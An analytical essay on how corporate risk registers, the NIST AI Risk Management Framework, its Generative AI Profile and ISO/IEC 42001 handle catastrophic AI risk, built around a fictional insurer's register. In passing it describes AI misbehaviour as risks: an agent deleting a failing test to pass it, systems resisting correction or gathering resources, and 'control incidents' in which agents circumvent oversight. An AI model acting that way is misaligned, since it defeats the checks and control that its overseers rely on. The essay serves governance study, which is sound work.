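# How Corporate Risk Frameworks Treat Catastrophic AI Risk

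## Risk registers, standards and catastrophic AI risk

Enterprise risk management means identifying, scoring and treating all of an organisation's risks in one common process, so that a board can compare risks as different as a warehouse fire, a lawsuit and a data theft. Its main document is the risk register, a table that lists each risk with a score, an owner and planned measures. Companies that use artificial intelligence can add its risks to the same table. The register below is for a fictional insurance company that buys AI models from outside suppliers to answer customers, sort claims and issue payments. Its risk team scores each risk by rating likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplying the two.

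| No. | Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Score | Owner | Main control | Score after control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Privacy breach: the chatbot reveals customer records | 3 | 4 | 12 | Privacy officer | Limits on the records the chatbot can read | 8 |
| 2 | Biased output: the claims model disadvantages an ethnic group | 3 | 4 | 12 | Head of compliance | Yearly fairness test | 8 |
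| 3 | Wrong answers: the chatbot misstates policy terms | 5 | 2 | 10 | Head of customer service | Staff check a sample of answers | 6 |
| 4 | Supplier failure: the model goes offline | 3 | 3 | 9 | Head of IT operations | Contract with a second supplier | 6 |
| 5 | Copyright claim over generated text | 2 | 3 | 6 | General counsel | Supplier covers legal costs | 4 |
| 6 | Advanced AI acts against human intent | 1 | 5 | 5 | Chief information security officer | Staff approve each batch of payments | 5 |

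Rows 1 to 5 are familiar business problems. Row 6 concerns what researchers call misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. This can happen because a modern AI model acquires its behaviour in training, from examples and feedback, rather than from code that developers write line by line. In a minor case, a programming agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, using software tools) told to make a failing test pass might delete the test.

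Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that AI causes mass death, society-wide damage or a permanent loss of human control. Misalignment is one possible cause, since a sufficiently capable system with unintended goals might resist correction, or gather money and computing power that its operators cannot take back. People could also cause a catastrophe on purpose, without any misalignment, for instance by using a model to help build a biological weapon. Most misalignment is not catastrophic, but the six-word entry in row 6 covers everything from the deleted test to the end of human control.

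### One entry, from first draft to board

*Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual process for managing risk step by step. It was written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that publishes technical guidance. The paper covers computer security, but its steps are adapted from general models of risk management.

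The process starts with identifying risks. A usable entry describes a scenario, including the source of trouble, the conditions that let it happen, the things it would affect and the result. Quinn and colleagues consider "I'm worried about floods" impossible to analyse, and replace it with a hurricane whose storm surge floods the data centre, damages file servers and costs the business revenue. "Advanced AI acts against human intent" is much closer to the first entry than to the second. The insurer's team makes it workable by turning it into a scenario in which the AI agent that settles claims misreads its goal and pays thousands of them without grounds. This scenario is usable, but it is a far smaller event than a loss of human control, which now has no row in the register.

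The team then scores the scenario's likelihood and impact, which together make up its exposure. Expressed as a number, exposure is the loss multiplied by its probability. For likelihood, Quinn and colleagues point to earlier events and the experience of similar organisations. The insurer can look up privacy breaches at other insurers, but it finds nothing comparable for row 6 and scores its likelihood as 1. The row might already have been left out, because a company may set a minimum exposure for its register. Quinn and colleagues warn against arbitrary omissions, but they expect many risks to have exposures too low to need listing.

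Each row then gets a risk owner, the person responsible for keeping that risk within the company's requirements. In Quinn and colleagues' sample register, someone in human resources owns the risk that retirements leave the organisation short of staff, which works because human resources can hire. The insurer gives row 6 to its chief information security officer, who can restrict what the agent can access but has no say in how the supplier trained the model.

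The owner chooses controls, which are measures that make a risk less likely or less harmful. Some prevent an event, some detect it, and others limit the damage afterwards. Here the officer requires staff to approve each batch of payments. Risk managers call the use of controls mitigation. The owner could also accept the risk, avoid it by dropping the activity, or transfer part of it to someone else, typically an insurer. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a survey of unresolved questions about the most capable general-purpose models, does not count transfer or acceptance as mitigation, since neither reduces the harm itself. The survey also points out that many controls for such models are recent and some have no sustained record in real use, so a company cannot state their effectiveness as confidently as that of a sprinkler system.

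Residual risk is the risk that remains after the controls. Management compares it with the company's risk appetite, the amount of risk the company says it will accept in pursuit of its aims. The invented insurer has set its appetite at a score of 6. Rows 1 and 2 score 8, so they need more work. Row 6 still scores 5, because the scale has no likelihood below 1 and the control did not change the impact. That score is within the appetite, so the owner accepts the risk. Under the scheme of Quinn and colleagues, an accepted risk needs only monitoring.

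The last step is the report to the board. Departments send their registers upward, and at each level staff merge similar risks, put them on a common scale and decide which ones to pass on. Risks to staff retention and disaster recovery are hard to compare directly, so companies often express them in monetary terms first. The board receives a risk profile, which is a selection of the most significant risks; Quinn and colleagues give a top ten as an example. The insurer's directors read about privacy and bias, but row 6 reaches them, if at all, as part of a general line about technology risk.

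The scores are made up, so row 6's low ranking is not evidence about real registers. But the example shows how much can depend on one guess. If the team had scored likelihood as 2 instead of 1, and doubted that its control would help, it would have reported a residual score of 10 to the board, the highest in the table. Nobody at the company was careless, and its records gave no reason to choose 1 over 2.

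### Four features of catastrophic risk

Catastrophic AI risk differs from the risks in rows 1 to 5 in its scale and irreversibility. There are also no past frequencies from which to estimate its likelihood, and most of the harm would fall outside the company.

The obvious problem is scale. Suppose an insurer defines its highest impact score, 5, as "threatens the survival of the company". A ruinous fraud and an event that kills a million people would then get the same score.

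Irreversibility matters because risk management is a cycle. Quinn and colleagues advise organisations to study past losses and improve their methods. This works for a privacy breach, since the company can pay, repair the fault and score the risk better next year. A permanent loss of human control would leave no later chance to apply the lesson, so organisations have to learn beforehand from near misses, tests and reasoning.

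Ziosi and colleagues name loss of control as a risk that is hard to measure because there is no historical data. Many AI incident databases depend on voluntary reports, which tend to cover incidents that caught public attention, and no record of past incidents can include a kind of event that has not yet happened. Expert judgement may have to fill the gap, but the table does not show whether a score came from a short discussion or from ten years of claims data. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) adds a caution that is easily lost in a register: an organisation's inability to measure an AI risk does not imply that the risk is either high or low.

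The sample enterprise risk register of Quinn and colleagues records three kinds of impact, on finances, reputation and the organisation's mission. Harm to people outside the company appears in such a register mainly as fines, lost customers or damage to the company's reputation. For AI, NIST uses a wider definition of harm that includes harm to individuals, communities, society and the planet, and it notes that the people harmed are not always users of the system. Unlike an insurer's customers, people with no connection to the company cannot leave, and they would be nearly all of the victims in a catastrophe.

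None of these four features is unique to AI, and a dam above a town has most of them. But it is unusual for a risk register to list a risk that has all four features below a routine item such as a copyright claim.

### Guidance, standards and registers

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which the agency is now revising, is voluntary guidance. An organisation may follow all of it, part of it or none, and decides for itself how much risk is tolerable.

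ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard also from 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, records and reviews by which an organisation runs its AI work. An outside body can audit that system and certify that it meets the standard within a given scope. Ziosi and colleagues place ISO/IEC 42001 among the standards that committees largely developed before general-purpose AI emerged, with narrower systems in mind.

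A company scores specific risks in its internal risk register, which outsiders rarely see. Even if the company truthfully says that it follows the NIST framework or holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, an outsider cannot tell from this whether the register includes catastrophic AI risk, let alone how the company scored it.

### The same row at a deployer and at a frontier developer

The insurer is a deployer, meaning an organisation that uses AI systems, usually built by others, in its own work. A frontier developer trains the most capable general-purpose models. Both may write "advanced AI acts against human intent" in a risk register, but they will mean different things by it.

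For the insurer, as a deployer, the row is mostly about a product misbehaving on its premises. It can narrow the agent's permissions, keep a person in the approval chain, switch the product off or change supplier. These measures give it real control over the payment scenario, but it has very little over the catastrophic one, since it neither trained the model nor controls the other places where the model runs. A modest entry may well be right for such a company, provided nobody mistakes it for an assessment of the model itself.

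For the frontier developer, the row describes a risk from its own product. Its decisions about training, testing and release affect how likely the extreme outcome is for everyone. The danger also starts before release. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers often use their most advanced systems internally first, and that outsiders know far less about how companies make decisions about this internal use than about public launches. A score of 1 and a yearly review would be much more serious here than at the insurer.

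NIST observes that developers often lack information about how others will use a system, while deployers may not recognise that their use carries different risks from those the developer saw. Each can reasonably assume that the other is managing the larger problem. Some companies hold both roles. Ziosi and colleagues mention Microsoft and Google as companies that both produce AI and provide it in services, so a single row in such a company's register may have to cover both roles.

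### Absorption and flattening

In this section, "absorption" means including catastrophic AI risk as an ordinary entry in a general risk process. "Flattening" means losing, through that process, what sets catastrophic risk apart: its scale, irreversibility, uncertainty and effect on outsiders.

Official advice in the United States, from NIST, is to treat AI risks in general along with other critical risks such as cybersecurity and privacy, for more integrated results and greater efficiency. An earlier NIST draft on technology risk already listed artificial intelligence next to cybersecurity, privacy and supply chains. In October 2026 NIST opened a further draft for comment, *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), which covers how technology risk registers should feed the risk profile of a whole enterprise. The announcement, NIST's *Revision Now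 Available for Public Comment* (2026), lists "super intelligence" with privacy, supply chain and the Internet of Things, and proposes expressing all of them in financial, mission and reputational terms comparable with other business risks. Since an executive order of September 2026, "super intelligence" has been the federal government's term for AI of every kind, including chatbots. A company that follows this advice and also lists catastrophic risk will convert that risk into the same terms as the rest.

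An organisation can manage catastrophic AI risk in the same process as its other risks without treating it the same way. The NIST chapter that recommends this integration also advises that, where catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should cease in a safe manner until the organisation can manage them sufficiently. Under a rule like that, a catastrophic risk does not have to score higher than a privacy breach to get a response.

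The invented insurer could do something similar in an afternoon. It could record the scenario at its full scale beside the payment error, give a range of likelihoods instead of the single 1, and add a column for harm to people outside the company. It could also bar the owner from accepting the risk alone and send the row to the board every year, whatever its score. Row 6 would still have a number, an owner and a review date like the other rows. Quinn and colleagues allow for such changes. They let organisations add fields to a register and recognise that considerations other than exposure may affect priority.

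Adding AI risk to a corporate risk register could increase the attention a company gives to extreme outcomes, or reduce it. A risk outside the register has no owner, no budget and no date on which anyone must discuss it, and an employee who worries about it has no entry to cite. But an entry marked "accepted, review in twelve months" gives everyone a reason to regard the matter as dealt with, and a scenario about mistaken payments can take the only agenda slot that a larger scenario might have had. Both effects are plausible, and they could occur in the same company. Distinguishing them requires evidence of whether, once the entry exists, people spend more time or money on extreme outcomes, or ever delay a launch because of them.

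## What the NIST and ISO frameworks say about catastrophe

Companies keep their risk registers private, but the NIST framework is free to download and ISO/IEC 42001 is sold to the public. A company that builds its AI programme on either document adopts its definitions and list of tasks, so the wording helps determine whether any employee has to consider catastrophe. Neither document covers the subject in much detail. The NIST framework mentions catastrophic risk in only one sentence, which advises stopping development and deployment, and none of its listed tasks is tied to that risk. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to consider how its AI affects society, but lets the company decide how severe or likely an effect must be before it acts.

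### How NIST defines and organises risk

NIST defines risk as a composite measure of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. The agency adapted part of this wording from ISO 31000, the general international standard on risk management, so the definition covers good consequences as well as bad ones. For harmful events, risk is a function of the size of the harm and its likelihood, but NIST does not specify the function. The invented insurer's method of multiplying two scores fits the definition, but so would a rule that ranks any real possibility of mass death above every other risk.

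The Core of the NIST framework divides risk management into four functions. Govern covers policies, roles and culture across the organisation. Map covers establishing what an AI system is for, whom it could affect and what could go wrong. Measure covers testing and tracking, and Manage covers deciding what to do about the results. NIST splits these functions into 72 subcategories, each a short statement of something that should be true of the organisation, such as "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented" (MAP 1.5). NIST says the subcategories are not a checklist.

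NIST defines risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk in pursuit of its objectives, which is similar to risk appetite. Where no law or industry guideline sets a limit, NIST says organisations should define a reasonable one themselves. It also concedes that a framework of this kind may not work yet in some settings, because nobody has settled how to specify a tolerable level of AI risk. NIST gives no example, but catastrophic AI risk seems to be a good one, because governments and companies have not agreed on what probability of it would be tolerable.

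### The sentence on stopping

Several passages in the NIST framework touch on extreme harm, but none sets out a procedure for it. The executive summary says that AI risks can have high or low probability and high or low impact. An appendix says that they can be "bigger than an enterprise". The safety chapter reserves the most urgent priority and the most thorough process for risks of serious injury or death. That category would include a catastrophe, but also much smaller harms, such as a faulty surgical robot injuring a patient.

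NIST's framework uses the word "catastrophic" once, where it advises organisations to stop development and deployment until they can manage the risks. The advice applies to "unacceptable negative risk levels", such as when significant harm is imminent, severe harm is already occurring, or "catastrophic risks are present". Read literally, the last condition requires no sign that harm is near and sets no minimum probability, so a developer who thought a model had a small chance of causing mass death would have to stop. But a company can also use its own risk tolerance to decide what counts as "unacceptable". It can then resume when it judges the risk "sufficiently managed", which NIST does not define.

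To carry out that sentence using the 72 subcategories, a developer would first have to recognise that a catastrophic risk is present. Under MAP 5.1, the company identifies the likelihood and magnitude of each impact based on expected use, past uses in similar contexts, public incident reports, outside feedback "or other data". Most of that evidence concerns things that have already happened, although "other data" leaves room for expert judgement. MEASURE 1.1 has the company document any risk it cannot measure, and MEASURE 3.2 has it consider ways of tracking such risks, but neither makes an unmeasurable catastrophic risk a reason to stop.

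The decision to stop would fall under MANAGE 1.1, where the company determines whether the system achieves its purposes and whether development or deployment should proceed. However, NIST does not specify any finding that would require the company to stop. MEASURE 2.6 is firmer and calls for the company to demonstrate that a system it is about to deploy is safe, can fail safely and has residual risk within tolerance. For a frontier developer, that test may come late because some of the danger arises during training and internal use.

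NIST's AI Risk Management Framework says that development and deployment should stop when catastrophic risks are present, until those risks can be sufficiently managed. But MANAGE 1.3, one of the framework's subcategories, lists mitigating, transferring, avoiding and accepting as possible responses to high-priority risks, with no exception for catastrophic ones. A company that accepts a catastrophic risk is following MANAGE 1.3 but ignoring the sentence on stopping, and NIST does not say which prevails.

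MANAGE 2.4 covers the shutdown itself. Under it, the company has mechanisms and clear responsibilities to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" systems that behave inconsistently with their intended use. Of all the subcategories, this comes closest to misalignment, but it assumes that the operators can still switch the system off, which they could not do after a permanent loss of control. The Core contains nothing specific about the decision to resume.

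So most of the parts exist, and a willing company could assemble them into a working rule, but a company could also satisfy all 72 subcategories without asking whether a catastrophic risk was present. This is more likely because the sentence on stopping is in Part 1, the explanatory half of the document, while the Core is in Part 2. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) points out that practitioners who combine several frameworks usually work from tables that match ISO clauses to NIST functions and to articles of the European Union's AI Act. The sentence on stopping doesn't belong to any function, so a table built this way has no row for it.

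### The twelve risks of the Generative AI Profile

NIST supplements the framework with profiles, which apply it to a particular setting or technology. Its Generative AI Profile of July 2024 covers systems that produce text, images and other content. Dhiman counts more than two hundred suggested actions in it, each linked to one of the four functions. The Profile also lists twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse:

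1. Information or capabilities for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
2. Confabulation, meaning false content that a system presents with confidence
3. Dangerous, violent or hateful content
4. Data privacy
5. Environmental impacts
6. Harmful bias and homogenisation
7. Human-AI configuration
8. Information integrity, which includes disinformation
9. Information security
10. Intellectual property
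11. Obscene, degrading or abusive content
12. Value chain and component integration, meaning problems that arrive with a supplier's data, models or software

NIST lists the risks alphabetically by its own terms for them. Weapons of mass destruction come first only because NIST lists them under "CBRN" (chemical, biological, radiological, or nuclear), and chatbots' factual errors come second, under "confabulation."

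The weapons entry is plainly about catastrophe, and the information security entry could be, since NIST includes the use of AI in cyberattacks. Both concern people misusing a system. Neither misalignment nor loss of control is one of the twelve entries. The closest is human-AI configuration, which in the final text covers people relying too much on AI, distrusting it without reason, treating it as a person or becoming emotionally attached to it. NIST's public draft of April 2024 also mentioned misaligned goals and deceptive behaviour by AI systems under this heading, but the final definition leaves both out.

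NIST says in the Profile that it included only risks for which empirical evidence already existed and set aside speculative risks from more advanced future systems. This is a reasonable way to keep a list short, but it works against any risk whose worst form nobody has yet observed. Omitting risks for lack of evidence is also hard to reconcile with NIST's caution in the 2023 framework that an unmeasured risk may be high or low.

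The Profile improves on the framework's 2023 sentence about stopping by adding a task that a manager can assign. One suggested action under GOVERN 1.3 is to devise a plan for halting the development or deployment of a generative AI system that poses unacceptable negative risk. The company still decides what risk is unacceptable, and having a plan to halt does not commit it to halting.

NIST addressed deliberate misuse of the most capable models in separate draft guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, which it issued alongside the Profile. In *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources*, the law firm Akin Gump summarises the guidance as covering harm to individuals and threats to national security. A company that adopted only the framework and the Profile would not have this guidance in its programme.

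### What critics asked for and what they got

NIST knew about the issue while it was planning the framework. In 2021 it invited suggestions, and Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, replied that the framework should explicitly consider catastrophic risks, including those from the most advanced systems. He proposed using the standard formula of probability times consequence and counting harm to society as part of the consequence, so that a severe but unlikely event could still rank high. He also warned that many developers would be poorly placed to estimate the probability of novel or rare events, though they might do better at assessing the specific factors that make such events more likely or more harmful.

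NIST's Concept Paper of December 2021 called for an emphasis on the aggregate risk from low-probability, high-consequence effects, and mentioned "the need to ensure the alignment of ever more powerful advanced AI systems". Three months later, NIST published an Initial Draft of the framework without the passage. In *Comments on the Initial Draft of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, Schuett and Anderljung (2022), writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in Oxford, asked NIST to restore it. They said the most important thing missing from the draft was a discussion of catastrophic risks to society.

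While NIST was drafting its framework, four researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote text for it to adopt. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) reports that NIST had been open to addressing catastrophic risk but wanted general principles turned into instructions that companies could use. The researchers assumed that the agency might lack the resources to write these itself. The table compares their main requests with the framework that NIST published in January 2023.

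| Request | Made by | Final framework |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count harm to society as a consequence | Baum | Included in the definition of harm |
| Multiply probability by consequence | Baum | Risk is a "composite measure", with no formula |
| Restore the Concept Paper's passage on catastrophe | Schuett and Anderljung | Not restored; one sentence on stopping instead |
| Add a principle of alignment with human values and intentions | Schuett and Anderljung | Not added |
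| Make misuse and abuse a topic of its own | Schuett and Anderljung | "Abuse or misuse" added in brackets to a sentence on security |
| Recommend internal audits of how well the framework works | Schuett and Anderljung | Organisations "encouraged" to evaluate periodically |
| Commit to frequent updates, for example every two years | Schuett and Anderljung | Formal review by 2028 |
| Put catastrophic-risk factors into a scale for rating impact | Barrett and colleagues | No rating scale |

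The critics got the most of what they wanted on the definition of harm and the least on alignment. The final text uses the verb "align", but in a sentence about aligning people's decisions on design and use with intended aims and values. The Core has no separate entry for AI systems that pursue goals nobody gave them.

Schuett and Anderljung's request for internal audits was also relevant to catastrophic risk. They feared that some organisations would adopt the framework as a box-ticking exercise and engage only superficially with certain risks, especially improbable and severe ones, so they wanted someone inside the company whose job was to check. The final text partly meets this request by having independent assessors, or internal experts from outside the development team, take part in regular assessments. It does not direct them to look at rare, severe risks in particular.

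The sentence on stopping is stricter than any of Schuett and Anderljung's five key recommendations, none of which was a rule for halting development. NIST does not say in the framework which comments, if any, led to it. The agency rejected milder and more practical proposals, such as an extra principle, but included this stricter one without explaining how to carry it out.

### A scale for magnitude, and the Berkeley profile

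The proposal from Barrett and colleagues shows what practical instructions might have looked like. It rates the magnitude of an impact on a scale that NIST published in 2012 for cyber threats, almost unchanged. An impact is "high" if the event could have a severe or catastrophic effect on the organisation, individuals, other organisations or society as a whole, and "very high" if it could have several such effects. "Moderate" means a serious effect and "low" a limited one.

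They added a list of factors that could lead to severe or catastrophic consequences for society. One is that several critical services could fail together because their AI systems share weaknesses. Another is harm that builds up across a population, as when the same bias affects a large share of it. They also list systems with many high-impact uses beyond the intended one, including systems that speed up the improvement of AI. The last factor is large harm from "mis-specified goals", a route to misalignment that they describe in terms a risk manager can use. For example, developers might train a system on a crude short-term measure as a substitute for what they really want.

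As Baum suggested, an assessor can check for these factors without guessing the probability of a disaster. If the invented insurer had used the list, its risk team would have noticed that its supplier's general-purpose model has many uses beyond claims handling, and the row would have kept some record of the larger danger. Barrett and colleagues also tell assessors not to ignore scenarios that they cannot yet measure. They recommend listing trigger events in the risk register, such as a control failing or much more powerful AI arriving earlier than expected, so that the company reassesses the risk when one occurs.

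Like the scale it was modelled on, this scale can give the same "high" rating to a single death, a major financial loss and an event that devastates a country. This is because a single death can count as a severe or catastrophic effect on individuals, and a major financial loss can count as one on the organisation. The added factors help a company notice a catastrophic risk, but the rating does little to distinguish it from an ordinary fatal accident. Barrett and colleagues also allow companies to use numerical estimates of harm instead, which would distinguish the two.

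The same paper recommended that NIST later write a profile for general-purpose AI. The Berkeley group produced one itself in November 2023, the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI Systems (GPAIS) and Foundation Models*, and has since updated it. The profile follows NIST's numbering and adds guidance where NIST had left gaps. Under MAP 1.5, which covers risk tolerance, it calls for developers to set thresholds for unacceptable risk and quotes NIST's sentence on stopping as the reason. Under MAP 5.1, it expands the list of factors to include a system's capability to deceive or manipulate people and the "loss of understanding and control" of a system.

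Those two additions bring the sentence from Part 1 into a task in the Core and require an assessor to look for loss of control. The Berkeley profile does this without adding a function or subcategory. But the profile is a university's work, and a company can truthfully say that it follows the NIST framework without having read the profile. Several frontier developers have written their own thresholds into frontier safety frameworks, which are separate company policies.

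### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

NIST's framework is advice, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements that a company must meet to be certified. According to Dhiman, clauses 4 to 10 of the standard follow the same cycle as ISO 9001 on quality and ISO/IEC 27001 on information security, in which the company plans, acts, checks the results and makes corrections. Clause 6.1 contains the duties relevant to catastrophe.

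Clause 6.1.2 requires the company to define a risk assessment process that gives consistent and comparable results, and to use it to identify risks that help or hinder its AI objectives. The company then assesses the potential consequences of each risk for the organisation, individuals and societies, judges the likelihood where applicable, and compares the result with its own criteria. Because the process starts from the company's objectives, a company that names safety as one of them will find it natural to examine loss of control, while one that wants faster claims processing and lower costs will tend to find risks such as downtime.

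Clause 6.1.3 then covers risk treatment. The company chooses how to respond to each risk, decides which controls it needs, and checks them against the list in Annex A to make sure it has not overlooked a necessary one. It records the outcome in a statement of applicability, with reasons for including or excluding each control. Management must approve the treatment plan and accept the residual risks.

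Clause 6.1.4 requires the company to carry out an impact assessment of what a system's intended use and foreseeable misuse could do to individuals, groups and societies, and to take the results into account in its risk assessment. Dhiman describes this duty as applying where a system could have a high impact, so the company also has to judge which of its systems those are. ISO/IEC 42005 gives guidance on carrying out the impact assessment.

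| Step | What the company must do | What it may decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | State what its management system covers | Which activities to include |
| Risk criteria | Set criteria for acceptable risk | Where to draw the line |
| Risk assessment | Assess consequences for itself, individuals and societies | Which scenarios to examine and how to rate them |
| Risk treatment | Compare its controls with Annex A and justify exclusions | Which controls to use |
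| Residual risk | Obtain management's approval | How much to accept |
| Impact assessment | Document effects on people and society | How extreme an effect to consider |

Nothing in the right-hand column sets a limit on acceptable risk. As Dhiman notes, the standard governs how an organisation runs its processes and leaves the definition of high or unacceptable risk to context, contracts or, in the European Union, law. A frontier developer could meet clause 6.1 by studying loss of control for a year, or by recording in one line that the scenario was too unlikely to pursue, provided that it had followed its own process in reaching that view.

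The annexes add detail without closing this gap. Annex A contains 38 controls under nine objectives, which cover areas such as policies, data, the system life cycle and relations with suppliers. One control has the company assess and document the effects of its AI on society. The guidance in Annex B gives examples such as the economy, government, culture, and health and safety. A company could examine catastrophe under health and safety, but nothing directs it to. Annex C is an optional catalogue of objectives and risk sources. Dhiman mentions two of the risk sources, model drift (changes in a model's performance over time) and lack of explainability, and a third is the level of automation. All of these could contribute to a loss of control, but Annex C has no heading for misalignment itself.

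ISO/IEC 42001 is stricter about procedure than NIST's framework, because a certified company must consider harm to society, whereas a user of the NIST framework may leave out any subcategory. But it is weaker on catastrophe, because it has no counterpart to NIST's statement that development and deployment should stop when catastrophic risks are present.

ISO/IEC 23894, also from 2023, is a companion text that adapts ISO 31000 to AI. It contains only guidance, so a company cannot be certified for following it. It adds remarks on AI to each step of general risk management, and its annexes cover common objectives, risk sources and the stages of a system's life cycle. This helps a company that knows how to run a risk process but is unsure what can go wrong with a machine-learning model. However, it provides no scale for catastrophic harm and no threshold for stopping. Barrett and colleagues hoped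 that its users, too, would adopt their guidance.

### Does a general framework have to be vague?

NIST had a respectable reason for writing in general terms. It was carrying out an instruction from Congress, and its roadmap describes the framework as a voluntary resource for organisations of all sizes in any sector. An appendix to the framework adds that it should be non-prescriptive, easy to use and applicable to any AI technology. A hospital, a bank and a software firm with ten employees should all be able to use it. Most of these organisations could do little about a loss of control over frontier AI, and pages on the subject might persuade a small firm that the document was meant for someone else. NIST also warns that trying to eliminate risk entirely can waste scarce resources. Even Barrett and colleagues accept much of this. They wanted their guidance to fit existing enterprise risk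 management without unreasonable cost, and they recognised that too much detail for one industry can make a text unusable for others.

This argument explains why the framework has no numerical limits. A failure rate that is tolerable for a film recommendation would be absurd for a medical device, and any figure would soon be out of date. But the argument does not explain why the framework has no subcategory on catastrophe, because the Core is specific about other harms. MEASURE 2.10 covers privacy, MEASURE 2.11 covers fairness and bias, and MEASURE 2.12 covers environmental impact. Govern and Map both mention intellectual property infringement. NIST gave environmental impact its own subcategory even though many small firms have no more influence over the energy used to train a large model than over its alignment.

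Not every subcategory has to apply to every user. MEASURE 2.2 sets conditions for evaluations that involve human subjects, and a company that runs none can skip it. NIST could have written a similar subcategory under which an organisation whose system could contribute to catastrophic harm documents its criteria for stopping and resuming. A ten-person firm to which this didn't apply would only have had to read one more sentence. Schuett and Anderljung pointed out that NIST had already used "catastrophic" in its 2012 impact scale for cybersecurity, which was also meant for general use.

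The defence is more convincing for ISO/IEC 42001. Its clauses on risk are equally general about every kind of harm, so they are no less specific about catastrophe than about copyright or bias. The standard also needs to be the same for everyone, because a certificate would mean less if each industry had its own version.

NIST left misalignment out of both its framework and its Generative AI Profile, although the profile was the natural place for it. One can fairly defend the omission from the framework on the grounds that the framework was meant only as a common core, with details left to profiles. The Berkeley profile shows that this approach can work.

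### The unfinished revision

The current revision could change this, but nothing NIST has announced suggests it will. In mid-2026 the agency's web page for the *AI Risk Management Framework* described version 1.0 as being revised but gave no date for a new text. According to a notice above NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) on another of its sites, one source of the revision is the AI Action Plan of July 2025, in which the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

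The edit to the framework itself is small, because only one of the three topics, diversity, equity and inclusion, appears by name in the running text, in the category GOVERN 3. The Generative AI Profile would be affected more, since its twelve risks cover disinformation and environmental impacts. The sentence on stopping mentions none of the three topics. At the end of September 2026, NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a regularly updated topic page, still listed the framework under its original name, although the page itself used the government's new term for AI. NIST has also begun a profile for critical infrastructure, with a concept note in April 2026. Failures in critical infrastructure could be very large, so that profile may cover extreme harm in more detail than the framework does.

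NIST has gone further on loss of control outside the framework. In October 2026, it issued ten voluntary practices with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) builds on NIST's cybersecurity guidance and is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. It counts "control incidents" among the incidents that can occur in training and evaluation. In a control incident, agents take significant actions that nobody instructed, and thereby compromise the rules, controls or security measures that keep them within their task or under human oversight.

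This weakens NIST's 2024 reason for setting speculative risks aside. Agents that get around their controls are now a practical problem covered by federal guidance, though a permanent loss of control has no precedent. More guidance may follow. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on a meeting of more than 400 participants, which covered harm from unintended actions by AI as well as from misuse and malfunction. The announcement also lists an update to the agency's cybersecurity incident guidelines as future work.

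One of the ten practices closely resembles the sentence on stopping in the 2023 framework. After an incident, NIST, NSA and CISA want the organisation to verify and strengthen its containment before it lets the agent resume. The Core has no such condition for restarting. But the practice applies only after an agent has broken through a control, whereas the 2023 sentence applies as soon as a catastrophic risk is present.

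## Harm to the company and harm to everyone else

ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". Committees that write safety standards for products such as toys, lifts and machine tools use ISO/IEC Guide 51, which defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The guide defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment.

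Suppose a lift maker learns that one of its cables may be weak. Under Guide 51, the risk is the chance that a lift falls, combined with how badly the fall would hurt the passengers. Under ISO 31000, the company first has to name an objective, and the standard permits either preventing injuries or meeting a profit target. If the objective is to prevent injuries, the two definitions give much the same answer. If it is a profit target, injuries count only to the extent that they lead to lawsuits, recalls or lost orders.

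The two texts also differ on who decides how much risk is acceptable. Guide 51 ties tolerable risk to society's current values, whereas under ISO 31000 the organisation sets criteria that reflect its own values, objectives and resources. The European Union's AI Act follows Guide 51's definition of risk almost word for word.

The choice of definition makes little difference for most entries in a risk register. A privacy breach hurts customers, but it also brings fines and cancelled contracts, so a company that thinks only of profit still has a reason to prevent it. The choice matters for very large harms, because a company can't lose more than it has, even when the harm to others is far greater.

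### Why the owners' losses stop

A company's risk-bearing capacity is the largest loss it could absorb and still stay in business. A prudent board sets its risk appetite, the amount of risk it chooses to accept, well below that capacity. Capacity depends mainly on equity, which is the value of what a company owns minus what it owes. A loss greater than the equity ruins the company. The owners lose their shares, but limited liability means they do not have to pay for the rest of the loss.

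The owners' loss is therefore the harm or the company's equity, whichever is smaller. If *p* is the yearly probability of an event, *H* the harm it does and *E* the equity, the expected harm is *p* × *H*, while the owners' expected loss is *p* × min(*H*, *E*). Once *H* is larger than *E*, further harm does not increase the owners' expected loss.

A hypothetical firm has $2 billion of equity and a product with a 0.5% chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. The courts are certain to hold the firm liable for all of it. The expected harm is $500 million a year (0.5% of $100 billion), but the owners' expected loss is only $10 million (0.5% of $2 billion). The other $490 million falls on the victims, or on taxpayers if the government compensates them. The firm's engineers propose a safeguard that costs $50 million a year and halves the probability of the harm.

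| | Society as a whole | The firm's owners |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss if the event happens | $100 billion | $2 billion |
| Expected yearly loss without the safeguard | $500 million | $10 million |
| Expected yearly loss with the safeguard | $250 million | $5 million |
| Yearly value of the safeguard | $250 million | $5 million |
| Value minus the $50 million cost | Gain of $200 million | Loss of $45 million |

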